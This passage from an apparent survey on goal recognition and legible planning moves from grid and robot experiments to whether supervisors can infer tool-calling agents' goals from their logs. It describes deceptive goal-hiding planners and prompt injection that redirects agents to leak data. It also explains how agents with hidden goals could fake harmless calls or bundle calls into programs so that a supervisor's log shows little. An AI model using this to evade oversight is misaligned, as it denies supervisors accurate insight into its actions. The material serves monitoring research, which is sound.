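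The symmetry weakens if the planner doesn't have to reach its goal. Lepers and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for hiding its goal may do nothing. If the agent on the grid never moves, the observer's probability for each door stays at 0.5. An agent rewarded only for revealing its goal has to act. A planner that hides its goal therefore needs a firm requirement to achieve it, which transparent planning lacks.

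An agent that shows its goal aims for a single observer belief, certainty about the true goal, whereas an agent that hides its goal can aim for many different ones. The agent on the grid takes six moves or ten, depending on whether it aims to leave the observer evenly split between goals or certain of a false one. Cao and colleagues' agent is rewarded for both. One term of its reward is highest when the observer gives the true destination a probability of 0, and another pushes the probabilities of all five destinations towards one fifth.

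Hiding a goal stops resembling showing one when the observer learns how the agent plans. An observer who knows that the agent always goes left first when it wants L can be even surer after one step, so a legible agent loses nothing by publishing its method. Lepers and colleagues note that models of hiding have to assume that the observer doesn't suspect a trick. Without that assumption, an agent that hides its goal needs much more than a different target. A legible planner can work with a plan for the one goal it has, but Bernardini and colleagues' planner needs routes to every destination, including those the agent doesn't currently want, and has to send some agents on detours for the benefit of others. If the observer keeps learning, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the agent also has to change its routes once she can decode them, whereas a legible agent has no reason to change when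 a teammate learns to read it.

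## When the real observer differs from the assumed one

A teammate can learn to interpret a legible agent's actions, but the agent's planner has to start from a guess about how she reasons. If the guess is wrong, she may learn little from a plan computed to be clear, or infer the wrong goal. In MacNally and colleagues' experiments, IGC no longer outperformed LAMA when the observer counted landmarks instead of comparing costs. A real observer may also be used to different plans, be wrong about which actions are available, expect better or worse planning, or start with different priors.

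### Plans from a single planner

Researchers mostly test goal recognisers on the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published, or on a larger set derived from them. Heuristic search planners generated the observed actions in both sets, and neither set includes alternative plans for the same goal. On the two-door grid, such a test might contain only the plan that goes up four times and then left, so a recogniser could pass without being tested on the other fourteen shortest plans for L.

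*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* uses a planner to generate five different plans for each goal. It keeps a random share of the actions in each plan and counts how many of the five versions a recogniser solves. It tests only the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues. In one block-stacking example with half the actions missing, that method identified the right tower for only one of the five plans.

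The table shows the percentage of the recogniser's chosen goals that were correct. Each column gives the number of the five versions that the recogniser had to solve. Judging by the figures, a goal seems to have counted as a failure if the recogniser solved fewer than that.

| Actions visible | At least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 |
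| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 |

The figures have to fall from left to right because the requirement gets stricter, but the size of the fall shows how unevenly the recogniser treats plans for the same goal. The researchers attribute this unevenness to planner bias. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because the program dropped a different random selection of actions from each plan. With a tenth of the actions visible, the recogniser might have failed on some versions because the program had dropped the informative steps. Testing five random selections from a single plan would have shown how much of the fall was due to the random dropping. The choice of plan hardly mattered when every action was visible.

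The study still exposes a gap in the evidence for legible planning. A legible planner often chooses a plan that an ordinary planner would not return, so tests on ordinary plans provide little evidence of how well a recogniser will infer the goal from a legible one.

### An incomplete action model

*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Ramon Fraga Pereira's doctoral thesis, does not assume that the observer has a complete description of the actions. In his incomplete models, an action can have possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones. Each possible precondition or effect may or may not be real, so ten of them give 1,024 candidate models.

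The grid shows why it helps to record such doubts. Suppose walls block the moves left and up out of the start cell, so the agent has to step right on its way to door L. An observer who assumes both moves are open gives L a probability of 0.19. An observer who thinks they are equally likely to be both open or both blocked can average the likelihoods from the two maps, which gives L a probability of 0.31. She still favours R, but less strongly.

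Pereira extends the landmark scores to cover landmarks that depend on uncertain preconditions and effects, instead of running a planner on every candidate model. To test the extended scores, he took complete models and marked some of their information as only possible. He reports that recognition with the extended scores was fast, and more accurate than with the original scores at most levels of incompleteness.

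This approach deals only with doubts that somebody has written into the model. A wall that nobody suspected would still mislead the observer.

Pereira also considers continuous problems, such as navigation, in which a program learns from past observations how actions change the world. The observer's model is then slightly wrong everywhere, and he studies how its prediction errors affect recognition.

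A legible actor can allow for an observer's faulty model only if it knows what the observer believes, as the rescue robot did when it scored its routes on the commander's map.

### An actor who plans a little at a time

The soft rule still works when an agent wastes steps, but it fails when the agent makes an irreversible mistake. If the agent uses its only key on the wrong door, for example, no plan for its true goal contains the observed actions. c(G,O) is then infinite and the likelihood of that goal is 0, so the observer rules it out.

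Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an actor who plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

- The actor draws a search budget at random, which limits how many states it will examine. Medium-sized budgets are the most likely.
- It searches from its current state, choosing the next state s to examine with a probability proportional to exp{−f(s,g)/γ}. Here f(s,g) is the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining distance to goal g, and γ sets how random the search is.
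- When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan to the last state it chose.
- At the end of that partial plan, or if something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again.

The inference program SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses about the actor, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each new observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that observation. It extends a hypothesis's plan only when that plan runs out, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every goal in advance. It can also bring back a goal it dropped earlier.

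Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates the value of every action for each goal and assumes that the actor usually picks the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. One version of this baseline calculated the values from randomly sampled states. Another, which they call an oracle, concentrated on the states along the observed routes, which it was given in advance. No real observer would have that information. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the actions.

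| Domain | Goals | SIPS | Random-sampling baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.80 |
| Block words | 5 | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.96 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 0.65, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94, 1.00 |

SIPS was better than the oracle early on in three of the four domains, but by the three-quarter mark the oracle was ahead in all four. The random-sampling baseline did no better than chance in two domains because its computation had not converged, so it is a weak comparison there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test any of the planning-based recognisers described in earlier sections.

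Eight people watched ten routes through the maze of doors, keys and gems, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the oracle baseline. On one route, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People and SIPS switched to the goal that needed that key, but the baseline still rated the old goal as more likely, because it assigns a fairly high probability to undoing an earlier action by mistake.

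SIPS also coped with some actors that did not fit its model. When the actor's settings matched the ones it assumed, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 73% of the maze problems after three quarters of the actions. It did so in 79% for routes chosen by five people and 80% for optimal agents, but only 53% for agents that gave up searching much sooner than it assumed. In block words, the rate fell from 87% with matching settings to 43% for agents guided by a crude estimate of the distance to the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the goals of very erratic agents are hard to infer anyway.

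An observer who reasons like this would probably attribute the stacking and unstacking in the BASH example to poor planning, which would make it a much weaker signal of the goal. A step to the left on the grid avoids this problem because it is both efficient and revealing.

### Learning what an agent usually wants

Legible planners usually assume that the observer starts with equal priors. Faria and colleagues do so because it simplifies the formula for their legible reward. The assumption can make an actor stop signalling too soon if the observer initially strongly favoured another goal.

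Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, estimate priors from an agent's earlier behaviour. Their recogniser processes each past sequence of actions without using any prior. If the true goal is among those it ranks highest, it adds 1 to the count of every goal in that group. The prior is then

```
P(G) = (k + count of G) / (k·n + sum of all counts)
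```

where n is the number of candidate goals. The constant k, which they set to 1, keeps the prior of a goal that has never come up above 0. For the likelihood, they use the share of a goal's landmarks that the agent has achieved.

They learned priors from ten sequences per candidate goal, for two kinds of agent. One always pursued the same goal, and the other pursued a favourite half the time and otherwise tended to choose goals similar to it. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first, or tied for first, when a tenth of the actions were visible.

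| Domain | No learned prior | Agent with one goal | Agent with a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 22% | 68% | 44% |
| Grid with keys | 71% | 99% | 73% |
| Intrusion detection | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 62% | 100% | 80% |

When every action was visible, the recogniser was right every time without a learned prior. Adding priors learned from agents with a favourite goal reduced its accuracy in block stacking to 66%. This is probably because, without the prior, an average of 1.5 goals tied for first there, and a tie counted as a success if it included the true goal. The prior broke these ties about as accurately as choosing at random.

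The learned prior is also biased towards goals that are easy to recognise, because sequences that the recogniser gets wrong add nothing to the counts. Gusmão and colleagues attribute the errors in their estimated priors to having too few samples, but more samples would not remove this bias. The method also requires someone to supply the true goal after each sequence. Gusmão and colleagues leave for later work the case of an agent that pursues goals it doesn't want in order to distort the prior.

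### People watching a robot arm

Most of the experiments described so far used a program as the observer, and tests with people are rare. Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their rationality-based model captures how people judge legibility.

The best evidence that legible motion helps people comes from an experiment in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015). Eighteen people each worked with a robot to prepare tea orders. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone did the task with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only avoided collisions, predictable motion was efficient, and legible motion exaggerated the reach to make the target clearer.

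Dragan and colleagues measured coordination time, the time from when the robot starts moving until the person names the right cup or reaches for the right ingredients. When two cups stood close together, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were quicker. When the cups were far apart, the type of motion made no difference.

Total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some people identified the cup sooner but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. All the robot's movements lasted the same time, so the experiment didn't include any extra time that a longer legible reach might take.

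Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the efficient one, although it was less direct. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people rated the legible motion as more predictable because it made their job easier. In an online follow-up, 16 people with no task to coordinate chose the efficient motion as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.025 fits 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably made two choices that the test treated as independent.

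Functional motion did much worse than the other two, but the comparison was weak because the researchers had picked the least legible path from a small set.

### People watching a robot on a grid

For discrete actions, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* reports three small studies with paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the legibility study, participants saw the beginning of an office robot's route and guessed its goal. The instructions mentioned coffee and mail as possible goals but added that the robot might have other tasks, and the map also showed a plant and a trash bin.

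The robot could not go backwards or revisit a cell. One group saw it detour so far to the side that it could no longer reach the mail. A planner that considered only coffee and mail would treat this as nearly conclusive evidence that the goal was coffee, but 27 of the 30 people whose answers counted said the goal was neither. The other group saw an ordinary route towards the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal correctly.

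The study shows that people can read a detour very differently from how a recogniser with a closed list of goals reads it. It doesn't show how much the hint about other tasks contributed, because no group saw the detour without it. The researchers also suggest that people who know a robot is trying to be legible may be more willing to accept an inefficient route.

The other two studies tested the researchers' account of explicability. In one, 22 people rated how surprising the same kind of detour was on two maps, from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). They gave it 8.2 on the map with more routes to the goal and 7.6 on the map with fewer, probably because the robot had passed up more good alternatives on the first map. In the other, about 30 people saw a route that fitted two goals, and about 30 others saw a route that fitted one. Their surprise ratings did not differ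 significantly, but this is weak evidence that the number of fitting goals doesn't matter, since a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

### Observers who act or ask

The observer in a transparent planning task only watches, but a real one can move closer, check a log or ask a question. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) lets the observer plan such actions. In its version of the fugitive example, the police have a drone as well as fixed cameras. They can send the drone to a place that lies on every route to the airport but on no shortest route to the bus or train station.

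The program looks for the landmark that the fewest candidate goals share, then plans how to check it. If the check succeeds, the observer drops the goals without that landmark. This can rule out the correct goal, because a place that every route to one goal must pass may also lie on one of several shortest routes to another.

On 15 problems in each of seven domains, the active observer settled on the true goal earlier than a passive one. On a grid with keys, 52% of the actor's actions still remained when the active observer settled on the goal, against 40% for the passive one. In a domain with dockside robots, the figures were 66% and 44%. The comparison favours the active observer because all the actors followed optimal plans, the observer's own actions took no time, and a check on a landmark of the true goal came out positive or negative at random. From the description, it seems that such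 a check could succeed before the actor had reached the landmark.

Shvo and McIlraith had to prevent the observer from interfering, because their planner otherwise sometimes ruled out goals by making them impossible, for example by stealing keys or shutting down servers. Milder interference can be useful. If an efficient agent on the two-door grid has gone up twice and the observer then blocks the way up, the agent must turn left or right. This reveals its goal on the third move instead of the fifth, with no extra steps.

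Watching also takes time from other work. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) consider a robot that has to clean a bathroom, fetch food and open the right door for a person. They model the robot's problem as a POMDP whose state combines its own situation, the person's situation and the person's goal. The robot can do its chores, observe the person or commit to a guess, and each of these may lower its reward. In their preliminary experiments, the robot did best when it balanced chores with observation. An actor could do more to make its goal clear to such a robot by moving into its line of sight than by taking a more revealing route out of its view.

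An observer who can ask the actor about its plan has less need for legible behaviour. According to Shvo and McIlraith, earlier work by Mirsky and colleagues allows such questions, but it requires the actor to answer truthfully.

### How wrong the observer model can be

The next table shows what different observers of the two-door grid would conclude from an agent heading for L. Unless stated otherwise, each observer uses the soft rule with β = 1 and equal priors, as the actor assumes.

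| The real observer | Probability of L after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the actor's assumption | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Has β at 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Starts with 0.9 for R | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Starts with 0.99 for R | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Also considers a door at (−4,4) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Does not have L on her list | 0 | 0 |

A wrong β or a moderately wrong prior mostly affects how many steps the agent needs. The agent can guard against both by signalling for longer than its own model requires. The SIPS results are consistent with this, since SIPS still did fairly well with people and with optimal agents whose planning did not match its settings.

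A wrong map can be more serious at first, because it can make a step toward one goal count as evidence for another. In the example with unsuspected walls, the forced step to the right counts as evidence for R. But the agent then goes up and left, which brings the probability of L back to 0.5, and one more step left raises it to 0.87. A map error that affects only part of the route may therefore only delay recognition.

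Extra signalling can't correct an error in the list of goals. If the observer thinks the agent may want the door at (−4,4), every shortest route to L also fits that door, and the probability of L stays at 0.49 even when the agent reaches L. If L is missing from her list, or her prior for it is 0, no action by the agent will make her believe in it. A prior of 0.01 is nearly as bad here, because the grid has only two informative moves.

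The office-robot study suggests that people don't limit themselves to a fixed list of possible goals, which makes long detours risky as signals. It recommends picking a route that people would expect and that also reveals the goal. On the grid, the agent can do this by going left first. If every expected route is ambiguous until late, as in the corridor with two offices, it would be safer to tell the observer the goal.

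## Whether tool-calling agents fit the planning model

A tool-calling agent leaves an exact record of its calls, so a supervisor could try to infer its goal from them, as the observer of the two-door grid did from moves. The observer models described so far would support this inference if six premises hold:

1. Tools have known preconditions and effects.
2. The observer can list the candidate goals, and the list includes the true one.
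3. The agent's calls come close to a least-cost plan.
4. The observer can read each call.
5. The agent can reorder its steps, or add some, without doing harm.
6. The calls tell the observer something that a stated goal does not.

The premise about reordering matters only if the agent is supposed to signal its goal, but the other premises matter to anyone who infers goals from a log.

### Two tasks in one repository

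Suppose an agent works on a software repository, and its task is either to fix a failing test or to upgrade a library. Each task takes four calls:

| Task | Calls |
|---|---|
| Fix the test | read_config, read_test, edit_source, run_tests |
| Upgrade the library | read_config, read_lockfile, edit_lockfile, run_tests |

The lockfile records the exact version of every library the project uses. The agent can read its two files in either order, but it must read both before editing anything, and it runs the tests last. Every call costs 1. The observer uses the soft rule with β at 1 and starts with equal priors.

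If the agent reads the config first, the observer learns nothing about which task it is doing. Both tasks need this call, so its likelihood is 1 under each, and each task keeps a probability of 0.5.

If the agent reads the test first, the likelihood of the fix is again 1, because every plan for the fix includes this call. An agent upgrading the library could also read the test, but would then need five calls instead of four. Δ is therefore 1, the likelihood of the upgrade is 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and the posterior of the fix is 1/(1 + 0.27) ≈ 0.79. Reading the test first makes the agent's goal clearer without adding any calls.

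| Calls seen | Likelihood of fix | Likelihood of upgrade | Posterior of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_config | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| read_test | 1 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| read_config and read_test, in either order | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| The same, then edit_source | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| read_test, then read_lockfile | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The head start lasts for only one call. Once the agent has read both files, the order makes no difference. The probability of the fix drops from 0.79 to 0.65 when the agent reads the config second, because it could have read the two files in the other order at the same cost.

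The last row of the table is more worrying. Suppose the agent has a third task that the observer has not listed, such as documenting which library versions the tests depend on. It reads the test and then the lockfile. Completing either listed task with both of these reads would take five calls, so each task has a likelihood of only 0.27. After scaling, each has a probability of 0.5, as each door did when the agent on the grid walked away from both.

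An observer can catch this by checking the likelihoods before scaling them. The threshold is hard to choose, though, because even an agent that fixes the test without wasting a call has a likelihood of only 0.5 from its second call onwards.

### What a tool description leaves out

The example assumed that the observer knows what every tool needs and does. Most of the evidence on this assumption concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema that lists the arguments it accepts.

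A tool's schema describes how to call it, but may not show an observer when the call makes sense or what it changes. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer these preconditions and effects from the schemas and documentation of 100 made-up tools in areas such as calendars, email and documents. The models recovered nearly all the preconditions, with an average score of 1.00 out of 1, but scored 0.77 on effects. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the next tool needed the identifier of one particular event.

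This weakness matters for planning because effects link one action to the next. Babu and Iyer tested the inferred models at 283 steps of known correct runs, checking whether each model allowed the right next tool. With documentation alone, Claude Opus 4.8's models allowed it at 84.1% of the steps and Llama 3.3's at 60.4%. When Opus also saw records of the state before and after each call, its figure rose to 100%. That score probably overstates how well the method works, because the records came mostly from correct runs in the same artificial environment, and the models could only use a fixed vocabulary of facts that the researchers supplied.

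Real tools come with less documentation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools. Only 234 declared what their output looks like, and 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. Server providers can write whatever they like in them, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that the descriptions often don't match what the server supports.

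People can fill the gaps by hand. *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) maps tools from eight biomedical database servers to planning actions, one action per tool. None of the servers declared an output schema, so the researchers wrote the links between outputs and later inputs themselves. Their planner, which breaks a task down using recipes written in advance, produced an eight-step plan for finding drug targets that used eight of the servers' 140 tools. The system ran the plan three times against the live databases.

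Language models can also write the planning model. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes L2P, a software library that prompts a language model to write the types, facts and actions of a PDDL domain and then checks the syntax. The PDDL can pass this check and still describe a tool's behavior incorrectly.

MCP also has four optional hints for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, clients should assume the worst on all four if a server leaves them out. An untrusted server can also give false hints, for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Of the 1,856 tools, 325 had any such annotations. Even an accurate hint gives a planner little information, because it indicates that a tool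 changes something without specifying what.

A better approach is to enforce the preconditions and effects. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition that must hold before the agent can call it and a postcondition that the result must meet. The program discards any result that fails the check. With GPT-5.2 on a set of repository management tasks, the success rate was 45%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The postcondition covers only the recorded state and the returned result, so the check would not detect an unreported side effect. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), the tools are the four block-stacking actions, with stated preconditions and effects, and a fifth tool checks a whole plan without carrying it out. This works because the researchers also control the simulated blocks.

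Read-only tools don't fit the classical model well either. Reading a file changes nothing in the repository, and classical planning assumes the start state is known, so an optimal plan would leave out every read. The repository example works only because its facts include "the agent has read the test". An observer must therefore model what the agent knows as well as the state of the files.

### Goals that nobody listed

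The observer of the grid knew there were two doors. But an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can receive any task its user can describe, so an observer generally can't list all its possible goals.

In narrow settings, a list of common tasks might still cover most of what happens. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) offers some indirect support. In its recordings of people and agents using computers, the agents had fewer distinct goals than the people, and one agent had 45 distinct goals. But a list compiled from past recordings can't include new goals.

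An agent may also receive a new goal partway through its work. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post, language models follow instructions they find in content and can't reliably tell them apart from the user's. An attacker can put instructions in a web page or calendar event and trick the agent into sending out private data. If this happened to the agent in the repository, the goal that best explained its early calls would no longer explain the later ones. Because the soft rule fits a single plan to all the calls, it would count the calls made before the attack as evidence against the new goal.

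An observer who knows what the user asked for can consider only the assigned task, a few related tasks and a catch-all such as the random type that Miura and Zilberstein used, then watch for tool calls that the assigned task doesn't explain. Instead of purposes, she can also list possible outcomes, such as the agent deleting a file or sending data out of the company. This list is shorter because the agent's tools limit which outcomes it can cause.

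Neither approach adds the true goal to the list. In the repository, the agent that was documenting library versions would at best be labelled "something else", and a supervisor would have to look at the log to find out its goal.

### How direct the agents' routes are

The soft rule penalises waste, so it matters how wasteful agents are. Some language models plan well when they have a complete description of a problem. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking problems in PDDL with one solved example. The problems were simple enough that a formula gives the optimal cost. The researchers report that the model's plans stayed close to that cost on problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA, the classical planner from the transparent planning experiments, failed or found increasingly wasteful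 plans from about 25 goal blocks.

In their own tests, the model solved about 58% of these problems but only 21% optimally, so most of its valid plans must have been longer than necessary. When each tower contained two goal blocks, it still solved about 58%, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

Agents that use tools waste more, although the studies count waste in different ways:

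| Study | What the agents did | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| *CostBench* (2025) | Looked for the cheapest sequence of tool calls | GPT-5, the strongest model tested, found it in under 75% of tasks with eight steps |
| *OSWorld-Human* (2025) | Operated a computer | The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary |
| *AgentLens* (2026) | Repaired software | 50.7% of successful runs and 47.6% of failed ones contained redundant steps |
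| *SWE-Trail* (2026) | Repaired software | Runs averaged about 40 actions, of which about 7 were repeated reads |
| Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO* | Answered questions with web search and other tools | 68.0% of calls were removable |

The last figure comes from 221 runs by two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Stronger models don't remove the problem. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, studied six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that waste varied more between tasks and agent settings than between models.

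They also make a distinction that matters to an observer, between calls that fetch information the agent already has and detours, which look reasonable when the agent makes them but turn out to be unnecessary.

Repeated calls do limited damage to goal inference, because waste that is equal for every candidate goal cancels out. If the agent in the repository reads the config twice, the likelihood of its actions drops from 1 to 0.27 under both tasks, and each task's probability stays at 0.5.

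A detour still lowers the observer's estimate of the true goal after the agent returns to its task. Suppose the agent has to fix the test but reads the lockfile first, because a new library version may have broken the test. The observer then gives the upgrade a probability of 0.79. After the agent reads the config and the test and edits the source, the observer gives the fix a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.81 without the detour. Reading the lockfile was sensible because the agent did not know why the test was failing, but the observer's planner compares the agent's actions with a four-call plan that only someone who knew the cause could have chosen. Ramírez and Geffner's POMDP method would be fairer, since it allows for an agent that is gathering information, but the observer would then need a model of what the agent believes.

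An observer could instead learn how a particular agent behaves. In a study of terminal programs, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that an agent's repeated runs on 84 tasks followed more regular paths than different people's attempts at the same tasks. If that holds for other agents, records of past runs could replace the assumption of least cost, though only for tasks the agent has done before.

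Training can also make agents more efficient. Ye and colleagues rewarded models for finishing with fewer calls, relative to an estimate of how many each task needs. They trained models of three sizes, each of which could run in a low-effort or a high-effort mode. Five of the six versions answered more questions correctly than the original model with fewer calls, and the sixth matched the original's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls.

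### Calls that contain other calls

A log of tool calls is in some ways easier to read than a robot's movements. Each entry gives a tool's name and arguments, and an observer can collect entries from different systems in one format. Zeng and colleagues did this by sending all of an agent's requests to its model through an intermediate program that recorded every message, reply and tool call.

But an agent can now do much of its work inside a single call. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write one program to call all the tools they need. To summarise a very large data file, for example, an agent writes a script that loads the file, filters the rows, calculates the statistics and formats the answer. The script runs in a separate environment, and only the final result comes back to the model. In controlled observability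 terms, a log that records only "the agent ran a program" gives the same observation for almost every plan.

Developers have good reasons to work this way. In tests on ten servers, Felendler and colleagues found that working this way took less time and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* explains that the model otherwise has to process the output of each call just to copy it into the next one. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a two-hour sales meeting, whose transcript could add 50,000 tokens of processing.

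The observer can recover the hidden steps by reading the program before it runs. If the agent in the repository puts its four calls for the fix into one program, an observer who reads it first gives the fix a probability of 0.81. She could not learn as much from any single first call. But programs can branch, so their text may fit several courses of action, and the agent may revise and rerun a program that fails. The operator of the environment can deal with this by logging each tool call as the program makes it.

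Such a log comes too late for a supervisor who wants to intervene, because the calls may all finish within seconds. In that case, it doesn't help her if the agent reads the test first to make its first call informative. To intervene, she has to read the program before she lets it run.

### Which calls an agent can spare or repeat

Legible planners need some freedom to choose among plans. Read-only tools seem to provide it, since the agent can often read files in any order and an extra read changes nothing. Hints in the Model Context Protocol could mark read-only tools for a planner. The protocol's reference documentation defines an idempotent tool as one for which repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the tool's environment.

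Repeating a call can cause harm when the tool changes something. The robot that spelled ASH could take block A off and put it back any number of times. But an agent that repeats a payment to make its intention clear pays twice, and one that repeats a message bothers the recipient and can't take the message back. A transparent planner would need to exclude such calls from its signals.

Repeating an action is also a poor signal in the repository, even when it does no harm. If the agent reads the test a second time, the probability of the fix falls from 0.79 to 0.69, because the second read is a wasted step for the fix too. Further reads raise the probability, but never above 0.73.

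Some tool calls must come in a fixed order because one needs the output of another. In the drug-target plan of Jacopin and colleagues, the agent must look up the disease before it can get a list of genes, and it needs a gene before it can look up a protein. An agent with a different goal concerning the same disease would probably start with the same lookup, whether it was trying to show or hide its goal.

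Extra reads also have drawbacks. Ye and colleagues point out that the result of a call stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again on every later turn. Their training counts a repeated call twice in a run's total cost, which would teach an agent to avoid the kind of signalling that the robot with the blocks used.

Even reading data can be dangerous. The Model Context Protocol project's post describes three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A tool that searches emails may be safe in one session and risky in another, depending on what else the agent can do. If an agent reads a private file purely as a signal, a malicious instruction it encounters later could lead it to leak the contents.

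The agent can avoid all of these drawbacks by only reordering reads that the task needs anyway. It can then signal its goal only by choosing among equally short plans, as in the grid. In the repository, this gives one call of advance notice.

### Saying it and doing it

MacNally and colleagues are concerned that speech needs a shared protocol and that many robots talking would be noisy. These concerns matter little for a tool-calling agent, which already writes in its user's language and can put "I am fixing the failing test" at the top of its log.

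The calls are still worth reading as a check on that statement, because an agent may misdescribe its task or drift away from it, and its calls are what affect the repository. Its private reasoning often can't replace them, because readers may see only a summary of it or none at all. Zeng and colleagues could read all of Kimi-K3's reasoning, but only a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of the Claude models'.

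They also ran an experiment that bears indirectly on how closely an agent's text is linked to its actions. They sampled Kimi-K3's next action 16 times with its earlier reasoning in context and 16 times with all of that reasoning deleted. The actions differed significantly in 25.0% of the sampled turns on software repair tasks and in 37.9% on more general tool tasks. They found no significant difference in the other turns, though 16 samples per condition could have missed small changes. The experiment also concerned reasoning, which may differ from a goal that the agent states to its user. Still, the results suggest that an observer can't treat the text as a full account of what drives the tool calls.

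Agents also report on their work when they finish. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) analysed final reports by coding agents on 2,157 steps, including failures and successes. Such reports can help an auditor, but only after the agent has acted.

Calls can mislead as evidence of an agent's goal because the agent can choose them for effect. An agent with a hidden goal can read the test first just as easily as one that really is fixing it, so a harmless, optional read is about as easy to fake as a sentence about the agent's goal. Editing the source file is harder to fake because it commits the agent to a change that the other task doesn't need. A suspicious observer should therefore trust harmless, optional reads least, even though they are the safest calls for an agent to use as signals.

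Statements and calls work better together. A statement adds the agent's claimed goal to those the observer considers, and the calls give her evidence for or against it. The more she trusted the statement, the more slowly contrary calls lower the probability she gives that goal. Suppose the agent says it is fixing the test, then reads the lockfile and the config and edits the lockfile. An observer who started with equal priors gives the fix a probability of 0.19. One who started at 0.9 because she trusted the statement still gives it 0.68, although the agent has made every call for the upgrade except running the tests.

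### What the designers of tools can settle

Tool designers have the most control over preconditions, effects and the readability of calls. They can declare output schemas, make each tool do one thing, and have the program reject calls whose preconditions don't hold. If they replace a general command line with specific tools and log the calls that programs make, the observer gets a record she can interpret. The drawback is more separate calls, each with the overhead that led developers to combine calls in programs.

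Tool designers can make added calls safer by separating tools that read from tools that write. They can also let a payment tool accept a reference number so that a repeated request doesn't trigger a second payment, but no design can make it harmless to send the same message twice.

Designers can also change the environment so that an agent's goal shows earlier, as Keren and colleagues did. The repository has a worst-case distinctiveness of 1 because an efficient agent can hide its task for only one call, while it reads the config. If the designers split the config into one file for tests and one for libraries, each task still takes four calls, but an efficient agent's first call shows which task it has.

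They can't ensure that the observer's list includes the true goal. Withholding a tool for sending data reduces the harmful outcomes an agent can bring about, but the agent may still have a goal that nobody thought of. The split config, for example, would not expose the agent that documents library versions, because that agent would read both files.

Efficiency depends mostly on the model's training, the task and the software that runs the agent. Zeng and colleagues found that different versions of that software introduced different kinds of waste with the same model and task. Whether an observer learns anything from the calls beyond the agent's stated goal also depends on the agent. A designer can require particular calls before an edit, but an agent that knows the requirement will make those calls whatever it intends to do afterwards.

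## Language models as goal recognisers

An observer without an exact action model can use a language model to infer the agent's goal from the log. The language model's training probably covered what a lockfile is for, and it can suggest goals that nobody listed in advance. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how reliable these guesses are.

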